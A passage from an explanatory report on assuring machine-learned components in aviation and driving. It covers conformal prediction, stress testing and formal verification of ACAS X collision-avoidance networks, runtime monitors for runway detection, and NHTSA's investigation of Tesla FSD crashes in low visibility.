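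### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction is a method for attaching a margin of error to each output of a learned component. It needs no knowledge of how the component works. For the helicopter weight estimator, it could work as follows:

1. Testers set aside 99 take-offs for which they know the true weight, and which the developers did not use for training.
2. They calculate the estimator's error on each one and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
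3. They read off the 95th error. Suppose it is 400 kilograms.
4. From then on, the component reports every estimate as plus or minus 400 kilograms.

If the next take-off comes from the same mix as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of falling within the first 95. This holds for any network and any distribution of inputs, which makes the method attractive when nobody has a theory of how the component behaves.

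The 95 percent is an average over all take-offs. Suppose 5 percent of take-offs are at night. A component whose margin is always right by day and always wrong at night has exactly 95 percent coverage, so it meets the guarantee. A crew that flies only at night would never receive a correct margin. A performance envelope would have to exclude night flights unless the component had been shown to behave acceptably at night.

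Testers can give night flights their own margin by repeating the procedure with night flights alone. This works for a few groups that testers have identified. Each group needs at least 19 examples for the method to give a finite margin at 95 percent. If testers split each of the estimator's 14 parameters into a low and a high half, they get 16,384 groups and need at least 311,000 take-offs with known weights. They would still have no assurance about smaller regions within each group.

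This cannot be extended to a guarantee at every exact input without further assumptions. Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) set out this result in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, extending earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If inputs vary continuously and a method guarantees 95 percent coverage at each input for every possible distribution of the data, its margins must be infinitely wide on average at almost every input. An infinitely wide margin always contains the true value but gives no information about it.

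The reason is similar to why test points can miss a narrow dip. With continuous inputs, testers almost never see exactly the same input twice. For any new input, there are possible distributions in which the right answer is completely different in a tiny region around it, too small to contain any test case. A promise that covers those distributions has to allow for any answer.

Foygel Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee of 95 percent coverage for every group, named or not, that makes up at least 5 percent of inputs. A simple way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage to 99.75 percent, which widens the margins for everyone. Even if all the errors fell on one such group, at most 0.25/5, or 5 percent, of its members would be affected. They proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

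The theorem applies to both aircraft and networks, but aircraft engineers avoid its consequences because they can draw on physics for their assumptions. For a learned component, engineers would need something comparable, such as a proven limit on how fast its output can change.

### Why drivers and pilots need only short tests

Regulators license drivers after a test of less than an hour, and a private pilot in the United States can qualify with about 40 hours of flying. It may therefore seem unfair to ask for 275 million miles of driving from a machine.

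These tests alone provide almost no evidence about rare accidents. By the 3/*n* rule, 40 hours without an accident show only that the pilot's accident rate is probably below one every 13 hours. Ten miles without an injury show only that a driver probably causes fewer than 0.3 injuries per mile, but the actual rate on American roads is several hundred thousand times lower.

Driving examiners can rely on a short test because they already know a great deal about people. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so the accident rate of licensed drivers is well known. A new driver resembles them in eyesight, reflexes and fear of injury, and has spent years learning to recognise people, vehicles and weather. The test therefore mainly checks for the particular skills that other safe drivers have, and does not have to check whether the candidate would still recognise a truck after a few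 pixels in an image change.

A new learned component has no such population to draw on, because two networks with the same test score can still behave differently on other inputs. However, where the accuracy of many classifiers follows one line, as Miller and colleagues often found, a short test of a new classifier can draw on the record of older ones, much as a driving test does. This supports only a claim about average accuracy, and it does not support even that for the breast cancer classifiers.

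Cars driven by the same software count as one driver, so thousands of them can build up a single record, which is an advantage over human drivers. But the cars also share every fault, while human drivers' mistakes are mostly separate.

Human licensing also has gaps. The first officer on Flight 587 was a qualified airline pilot, yet his training and tests had not prevented the dangerous rudder reversals. Like other professional pilots, he received instruction, supervision and repeated checks, so his licence was never the only evidence that he could fly safely.

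Some testers want to use pilots' judgement to assess AI directly. Test pilots have long rated aircraft on numbered scales, including the Cooper-Harper scale for handling and the Bedford scale for workload, but these scales measure the pilot and the machine together. Robert Joslin, a former FAA test pilot, argues in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) that nobody has yet developed a scale specifically for aircraft with AI systems. He proposes a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale, which scores how serious a situation was when a pilot had to step in.

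| Condition of the flight | Pilot used an existing procedure | Pilot had to improvise | What the pilot prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 2 | Inconvenience |
| Abnormal | 3 | 4 | Minor damage or injury |
| Emergency | 5 | 6 | Major damage, serious injury or death |

Pilots sometimes step in when they don't need to, or make matters worse, so Joslin proposes that testers check whether each intervention was appropriate. The article gives his own view, not the department's policy. He also presented the scale at a flight-test safety workshop in 2026, in a talk listed as *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for Identifying and Categorizing Pilot Contributions*.

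Such a scale could help testers learn from fewer flights, because interventions happen more often than accidents. If a pilot has to step in on one flight in 100, 1,000 flights will give about ten cases to study, probably without a crash. But testers can convert interventions into an accident rate only if they know how often an intervention prevented an accident and how often pilots fail to notice the danger. A flight with no interventions also gives little evidence about conditions the crew did not meet.

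## Searching for failures and proving their absence

Random testing gives little evidence about the worst case. Testers can learn about it by deliberately searching for failures, or by trying to prove that a component has none within stated limits. Researchers have tried both on ACAS X, a family of systems that tell a pilot or an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a mid-air collision.

### A search for the most likely failure

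Nearly every safety system fails in some circumstances. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for anyone to avoid it. A designer learns little from knowing that such a crash is possible, so *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely failure.

Their method needs a simulator that contains the system under test, and a model of the disturbances it may meet, such as changes of course by another pilot. The model gives each disturbance a probability. The search works as follows:

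1. A search program picks a disturbance for each second of a simulated flight.
2. It scores each choice by the logarithm of its probability, so rare disturbances cost more than common ones.
3. If the flight ends in a failure, the program adds a large reward. Otherwise it subtracts the miss distance, so that near misses score better than wide ones.
4. It starts another flight, mostly repeating choices that have scored well but sometimes trying new ones.

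Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring failure is also the most probable one the program has found. Suppose that in each second another pilot flies level with probability 0.9, climbs with probability 0.09 and dives with probability 0.01. Over five seconds, one dive or three climbs would cause a near collision. The probability of a particular sequence with one dive is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.0066, and that of one with three climbs is 0.9² × 0.09³, or about 0.0006. The search would report the sequence with the dive, even though a dive is less likely than a climb in any given second.

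The program can search for failures without information about how the system works. The FAA supplied prototypes of ACAS X as compiled software that hid its internal state, so Lee and colleagues had the program choose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, which lets engineers replay any failure.

### Near collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes that tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Designers calculated the prototypes' rules by mathematical optimisation instead of training a network, but the same search for failures would work on a learned component.

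In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues took 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar records and searched each with 2,000 simulated flights. They found a near collision in 18 of the 100. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond, so one began to climb from below the other.

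With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system gave all three the same vertical rate to follow. They flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew this could happen and were working on it.

The figure of 18 in 100 is not a failure rate, because the program chose the other pilot's worst plausible moves. When researchers simulated about six million random encounters from the same radar-based model, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. Random simulation is the right way to estimate that rate but a poor way to find the causes of failures. Given the same computing time as the search, it found no near collisions in the 100 encounters.

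Lee and colleagues also searched for flights in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the older system it was to replace, did not. They found 28, while an equally long search for flights in which only TCAS failed found 39. Some of the 28 failures occurred because ACAS X warns later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In large random simulations, ACAS X had 17 to 54 percent fewer near collisions than TCAS, so a system can be safer on average and still fail in situations that its predecessor handled.

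### What an empty search shows

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, but could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. The 3/*n* rule from random testing does not apply, because the simulated flights are not independent random draws. A different search may also find failures that an earlier one missed, as newly trained attackers did against the strengthened Go programs.

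When a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on how good the search is at finding them. Testers can check this by planting known faults in the system and counting how many the program finds. If it finds 19 of 20, an empty result is some evidence that the system has no similar faults, but not that it has no faults of another kind.

Errors in the simulator further limit the evidence. The ACAS X simulator had perfect sensors, so it could not reveal failures that begin with a bad measurement. It also left out the early alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic, so it probably exaggerated the risk of a sudden swerve towards another aircraft. Some simulated flights began from positions that real aircraft might never reach.

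Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. Engineers can replay a reported failure and decide that no pilot would fly that way, but if the simulator leaves out a real cause of failure, they have nothing to examine. The ranking of failures also depends on the disturbance model, because a manoeuvre wrongly modelled as very rare will rank low.

### A search for the edge of good performance

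The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, searches for where safe conditions end, which an operator cannot learn from a list of likely failures. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation on the methods behind RAPT, defines a performance boundary as a place where a small change in the test scenario causes a large change in a vehicle's behaviour. Naval test centres have used RAPT to find conditions that make unmanned underwater vehicles behave unsafely.

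Boundary search saves tests because testers learn little from a scenario whose outcome they can already predict. Suppose an underwater vehicle passes safely through a 10-metre gap between obstacles but hits something when the gap is 2 metres. Testers can try 6 metres, then keep testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. Ten tests locate the boundary to within a centimetre, whereas testing at every centimetre would take about 800.

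With several variables, such as current, speed and the position of obstacles, the boundary is a surface and simple halving no longer works. The patent document *Determining Performance of Autonomy Decision-Making Engines* describes a method for this case. A program simulates some scenarios and fits a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts the results of others. It uses the surrogate to choose further scenarios, groups the results by performance score, and places boundaries between the groups. It then ranks scenarios by their distance from a boundary so that engineers can choose which ones to try with a real vehicle.

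The result is close to a performance envelope, because it defines regions by conditions that an operator may be able to observe. But it can still miss a narrow region where the system fails. In the example, if the vehicle also failed at exactly 7 metres, testers who had seen it pass at 6 would never test it there.

Boundary search therefore works better for a vehicle's overall decisions, with a few scenario variables, than for an image classifier's individual answers. For the classifier, it could find only the fog density at which average accuracy drops below a limit.

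### How to prove something about a small network

Formal verification can rule out failures that a search might miss. It is a mathematical proof that a component's output meets a stated property for every input in a stated region. The region is often a box, defined by a minimum and maximum value for each input variable.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. As before, r(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The output is

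y = r(x₁ + x₂) + r(x₁ − x₂)

Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. The simplest method is to add the largest values the two units can take. Each unit can reach 2, so this gives a limit of 4, which is too high to prove the property. The limit is loose because the first unit reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1, so they can't reach 2 together.

We can solve the problem by splitting it into cases, each of which fixes every unit as active (passing its total on) or inactive (giving zero). Within each case the network is linear, so standard methods can find its largest value in the part of the box where that case applies.

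| r(x₁ + x₂) | r(x₁ − x₂) | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 1.5, the same method would have produced a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the output is 2.

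The difficulty is again the number of combinations, which for 300 units can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number that a computer has to examine. It starts with values that may break the rule for some units, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing that unit several times.

The program also keeps recalculating the range of each unit's total. If the total must be positive in the current case, the unit is active and needs no split. After the program had split about a tenth of the units, these ranges often determined whether each remaining unit was active. The problem is still NP-hard, as is finding the exact distance to the nearest error.

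### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried their program on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that gives turn advice for unmanned aircraft. Its original table of advice took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five possible previous pieces of advice. Each has 300 units and five inputs:

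- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to one's own
- one's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Each network scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. Before the proofs, engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out errors between the tested points.

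The table shows Katz and colleagues' results from checking ten properties. The times are totals for the networks for which the program reached an answer.

| Property | Result | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
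| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 |
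| The advice is consistent in three other regions (three properties) | Each proved for 1 network | 83 |

The property that failed in 35 networks was too strict, and the developers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which can make "clear of conflict" the worst-scoring option even when the intruder is far away. In the "weak left" case, the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate, and the developers planned to retrain it. A retrained network has new parameters, so the old proofs no longer apply to it.

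Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change one network's advice. Around one point, the program took 6 seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 each, on the network's own scale, would not change the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours, more than 2,000 times as long, largely because more units can switch between active and inactive when the inputs can vary more.

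### From the network to the aircraft

One of the proved properties is that the network will advise a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property covers only a single decision. If the network alternated between advising left and right turns every second, it would satisfy the property each time, but an aircraft following its advice would keep flying almost straight at the intruder.

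To show that aircraft avoid collisions, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the advice changes the aircraft's position, which then affects the next piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

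They worked backwards from collisions:

1. They divided all the possible collision states into small regions of position, speed and heading. A collision here means a near mid-air collision.
2. For each region, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for each possible piece of advice.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states, after rounding them to a grid, and kept only the states in which the networks would really have given that advice.
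4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, or until they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active.

If every backward path ends before reaching the starting distance, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one reaches it, that system can go from a normal encounter to a collision. When the method found such paths, Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they had examples in which the original networks, without rounding, also allowed a collision.

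Katz and colleagues' earlier proofs were correct, but they covered only what each network would advise in certain regions. Bak and Tran asked what happens after a long series of such decisions. Proofs about a component do not establish how the whole system will behave, just as the Electra's flutter tests were correct for an undamaged aeroplane but did not cover one with a broken engine mounting.

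A system proof is still possible in some cases. Bak and Tran could guarantee that the system with rounded inputs was safe when they set tighter limits on the speed of its own aircraft, which amounts to giving it a smaller envelope. The guarantee holds only if engineers build the rounding into the real system. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on toward each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks, and they could pass within 500 feet of each other unnoticed. Bak and Tran say engineers could extend the method to cover the time between checks.

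The guarantee also assumes that the intruder never turns. Lee and colleagues' search allowed intruders to turn, climb and dive, but could not show that any encounter was safe. Engineers therefore need both methods, even for a system with only a few inputs.

### How large verified networks are now

Researchers who verify neural networks hold a yearly competition in which programs try to prove or disprove the same set of properties within a time limit. Eleven teams entered 13 programs in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

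The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses a graphics processor to calculate limits on each layer's output, and splits cases only where those limits are too loose. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, some of which originally took days to check, but programs now get 116 seconds for each one.

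The table shows the range of networks in the competition. Not every program solved every task.

| Network's job | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What the task covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a simple controlled system will stay safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within stated ranges |
| Advise turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Large regions of possible encounters |
| Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Changes to some sensor readings, and some wider ranges |
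| Classify small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of 1/255 in each pixel value |
| Classify photographs with VGG-16, an older image network | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them |

VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its verification tasks cover far less of the range of inputs it might receive. Researchers made the vision transformers unusually small so that programs had a chance of verifying them, and these networks label only about 60 percent of ordinary photographs correctly.

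The 94 percent is not the chance of verifying an arbitrary network, because the entrants voted on which sets of tasks to include in the main part of the competition, and the people who proposed the tasks chose the size of each box. Some had removed the easy cases, which makes the score more impressive, but nobody set a task such as "the classifier recognises every truck".

A proof can also be wrong if the program that produces it has a bug. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the program in fourth place gave 94. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using an AI coding assistant, came second and gave none.

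The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a task. A valid counterexample from one program shows that another program's claimed proof is false, but a false proof goes unnoticed if no other program contradicts it. Task designers therefore hide counterexamples in some tasks. In the longer term, the organisers want programs to output proofs that separate software can check. Checkable proofs matter more in certification than in a competition, because a manufacturer might rely on a single program.

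### Why images resist proof

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can define a region of inputs by giving a range for each one, such as a distance of up to 60,760 feet and a speed of 100 to 1,200 feet per second. Every point in the region describes a possible encounter, and the correct advice is often clear. Nobody can define a similar region that contains all images of a runway and no other images.

A box of pixel values is a poor substitute for the set of runway images, which has a complicated shape that no box fits. Suppose a runway marking has a brightness of 0.9 and the tarmac beside it has a brightness of 0.2. If the camera moves so that the edge of the marking shifts by one pixel, some values change by 0.7, about 180 times the change of 1/255 that the vision transformer tasks allow. But a box that let every pixel change by 0.7 would also contain images with no visible runway, for which "runway"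 would be the wrong answer.

Pedestrians are even harder, because they differ in clothing, posture and size, and other objects may partly hide them. A precise rule that separated all images of pedestrians from all other images would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and nobody has one.

One way round the problem is to put an image generator in front of the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a task based on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A second network generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A program can treat the two networks as one and try to prove a property for every combination of the four numbers.

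This replaces thousands of pixels with a few variables, two of which an engineer can interpret. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway reflecting the sun. The generator is also learned, so engineers need separate evidence that its images match those from the camera.

### A small box and a whole operating domain

Most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness, meaning that no change smaller than a stated size alters the answer for one image. Ladner and colleagues include results for a classifier that is right on 83.5 percent of a set of small photographs. For 66 percent of the set, a program proved that the classifier stays right under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. The program ran out of time on another 6.6 percent.

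Such a guarantee is useful against an attacker who can make only tiny changes, and it covers every change in the box, including ones that no search would find. Training a classifier for it also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. When researchers trained the same type of classifier to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it classified only 57 percent of them correctly, and the program could prove robustness for 35 percent.

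A classifier can be robust and still be wrong. One that answers "runway" to every image is perfectly robust, because no change to the image alters its answer. Proving that an answer is correct throughout the box requires the right label for the image at its centre. People supply that label in testing, but no one does in flight, so software there might be able to prove that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. The 66 percent figure is therefore still only an average over test photographs.

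A guarantee over an ODD would have to cover every permitted condition, and one could try to build it from many proofs that each cover a small range of conditions. In another competition task, a classifier for indoor robots has to give the same answer when the camera turns by up to about 0.00025 degrees either way. Cappi and colleagues' runway ODD allows 20 degrees of yaw, 8 of pitch and 20 of roll. If each proof covered a range of 0.0005 degrees in each angle, the full ranges would require 40,000 × 16,000 × 40,000 proofs, or about 26 trillion. At one proof per second, that would take roughly 800,000 years, not including variations in distance, light or weather.

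This calculation is only a rough indication, because larger boxes may be provable for a runway network. Still, the difference is too large for somewhat faster programs to remove. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, also concludes that aviation needs significant advances in methods and certification before it can safely rely on such components.

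A proof over the whole ODD is more realistic for a network with a few physical inputs. The smallest networks in the competition already have tasks that cover every state within stated ranges. For such a network, a proof can rule out unexpected behavior between the test points, as physics does for a wing.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of evidence by applying each to a different part of the system. For example, they might prove that a taxiing controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whenever the camera component estimates its position to within one metre. They would then test how often the estimate is that accurate within the ODD. If the error exceeds one metre in one image in 1,000, the proof does not cover those moments, and the aircraft needs another safeguard for them, such as a trusted monitor.

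## Keeping a deployed system inside its limits

A test result or proof about a system applies only under the conditions it covers. Once in service, the system needs a way to detect when it has left those conditions and a way to stay safe when it does. An ordinary aircraft can detect this mostly from instruments that measure speed, altitude and load factor. No ready-made instrument measures whether an image resembles the training data of a camera-based component, so designers have to build one.

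### Three checks on a landing image

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of check and tests them on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

- **A range check** compares measured parameters with the written operational design domain (ODD). It uses the aircraft's position and angles, which satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply, and rejects an image if any of them is outside the six ranges that Cappi and colleagues set.
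- **Out-of-distribution detection** flags inputs unlike the training data. The detector measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1 percent.
- **An error monitor** examines the network's own response. It stores the ranges of internal values that the network produced when it was right about training images, and rejects an answer if the new values fall outside them. A simpler error monitor uses the network's confidence in its answer.

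Engineers can verify a range check fairly easily because it consists of written rules, but it can check only what a sensor measures. The runway images came with no record of the weather, so the range check could not enforce the operational design domain's requirement for clear conditions.

### A detection score and its threshold

Most out-of-distribution detectors calculate a score for each input and compare it with a preset threshold, as *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains. One common choice is the energy score. If a classifier gives its *k* possible labels the raw scores s₁ to sₖ, the energy score is

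E = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₖ)

A low E means that no label received a high score, which suggests an unfamiliar image. The classifier's confidence is e raised to the highest score, divided by the sum in the brackets, so it depends only on the gaps between scores. A classifier that scores "truck", "car" and "bus" at 9, 1 and 1 has a confidence of 99.9 percent and an E of about 9. Scores of 3, −5 and −5 give the same confidence, but an E of about 3.

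The threshold determines how many alarms are false and how many unfamiliar images the detector misses. Suppose E follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, centred on 9 for familiar images and on 5 for unfamiliar ones. The detector rejects any image whose E is below a threshold *t*. With Φ again standing for the normal distribution function,

false alarm rate = Φ((t − 9)/2)

miss rate = 1 − Φ((t − 5)/2)

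The table applies these formulas to 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 50% | 225 | 50 |
| 7 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1,571 | 16 |
| 9 | 50% | 2.3% | 4,950 | 2 |

No threshold keeps the errors in both columns low, because the two distributions overlap. Unfamiliar images are also rare in this example, so most alarms are false at every threshold. At a threshold of 7, about one alarm in 20 is real.

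Developers can measure the false alarm rate on ordinary images. To measure the miss rate, they need examples of the unfamiliar images the system will receive, and they cannot know all of these in advance. A detector that catches 84 percent of the unfamiliar images in a laboratory test may catch a much smaller share of another kind.

### Whether a detector can be learned at all

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) examined this difficulty mathematically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In learning theory, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result, whatever distributions the data come from. They found a condition that any learnable detection task must meet, and used it to prove that no algorithm can do this in several settings.

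For example, suppose a detector learns from familiar images whose brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The unfamiliar images that appear later might all have a brightness between 9 and 10, in which case the best detector rejects that band, or they might all have a brightness between 0 and 1, in which case it rejects that band instead. The training images are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from them cannot tell which band to reject, however many images it has. Rejecting both bands doubles the false alarms, from 10 to 20 percent of familiar images, and rejecting every band in which unfamiliar images might appear leaves nothing to accept.

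The example works because the unfamiliar images overlap with the familiar ones. If every unfamiliar image had a brightness above 10, the detector could separate the two groups perfectly. Fang and colleagues also note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one amount of training data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. With this weaker requirement, several of the negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. However, the weaker guarantee is harder for a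 certifier to use, because someone has to know enough about the case to tell when there is enough data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would be a poor safety monitor for a component that often handles unfamiliar inputs correctly or fails on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that both happen, so monitors should be judged by how many wrong answers they stop.

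Researchers brightened photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and finally 37.9 percent. Nobody can say objectively at which step the photographs became unfamiliar. Suppose a detector treats the first step as unfamiliar and receives 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 brightened by that amount. If it sorts them perfectly, it rejects all the brightened ones, which prevents 196 errors but also discards 804 correct answers. It accepts all the originals, including 63 that the classifier gets wrong.

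*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a classifier often gets some of its own training examples wrong, although these are familiar by definition. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors improved when they were fitted only to the training examples that the classifier had handled correctly.

Many detectors also fail at their stated task, recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise detectors that treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. A classifier may be uncertain about a truck half hidden behind a wall even if its training data included many such scenes, and it may confidently label a tanker as a van if its training data included no tankers of that kind. Li and colleagues find a similar confusion in detectors that measure how far an input's features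 inside the classifier lie from those of the training data. In their results, larger models, more data and combinations of the two methods did not remove these errors.

### How much the checks caught

Dario and colleagues measured all three checks by the errors they stopped, using 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. They counted an answer as right only if the area shared by the network's box around the runway and the true box was at least 70 percent of the total area the two boxes covered. By that standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images.

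The table's middle columns are percentages of all images. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, is the error rate on the images that passed the checks.

| Check | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Range check | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
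| Error monitor | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the checks stopped almost half the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images to do so. Rejecting that many at random would have stopped about 41 percent of the errors. The network was hardly more reliable on the remaining images than it had been before. The range check and the out-of-distribution detector each did slightly better than random rejection, but chance could explain the difference. Only the error monitor was clearly better, because it stopped about the same number of errors while rejecting far fewer correct answers.

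The range check is still useful because it is meant to enforce the written limits. But on these images, being outside the limits was only weakly related to whether the network made an error. The network was trained only on images inside the ranges, yet it often handled images outside them correctly too.

The checks behaved very differently on damaged images. Dario and colleagues added fog, blur, noise and brightness changes at three strengths. The range check could not respond to any of these, because the aircraft's position and angles stayed the same. The table gives some results for the other two checks, again as percentages of all images.

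| Damage | Network wrong | Errors stopped by the out-of-distribution detector | Right answers it rejected | Errors stopped by the error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 |

In heavy noise, the out-of-distribution detector rejected every image, as a designer would want. In heavy fog, it rejected nearly all the network's wrong answers but also 94 percent of its right ones. Medium blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the detector rejected only about 19 percent of the blurred images, the same as for undamaged ones. The blur evidently changed the four image properties too little to cross a threshold.

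The error monitor did worst in heavy noise, where the network made the most errors. The network was wrong on 81.6 percent of those images, and the monitor stopped only about one error in 17. A monitor that relies on the network's internal values can fail under the same conditions as the network.

Dario and colleagues used deliberately simple checks, and better ones may reject fewer correct answers. They also consider it acceptable to reject damaged images often if such damage is rare. But they conclude that the checks would still make a safety-critical system unavailable too often.

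### When a car does not detect that it cannot see

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a possible failure of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while a driver supervises and must be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and use cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

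NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the car had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

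Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has since described a new way of processing camera signals that it says eliminates glare problems.

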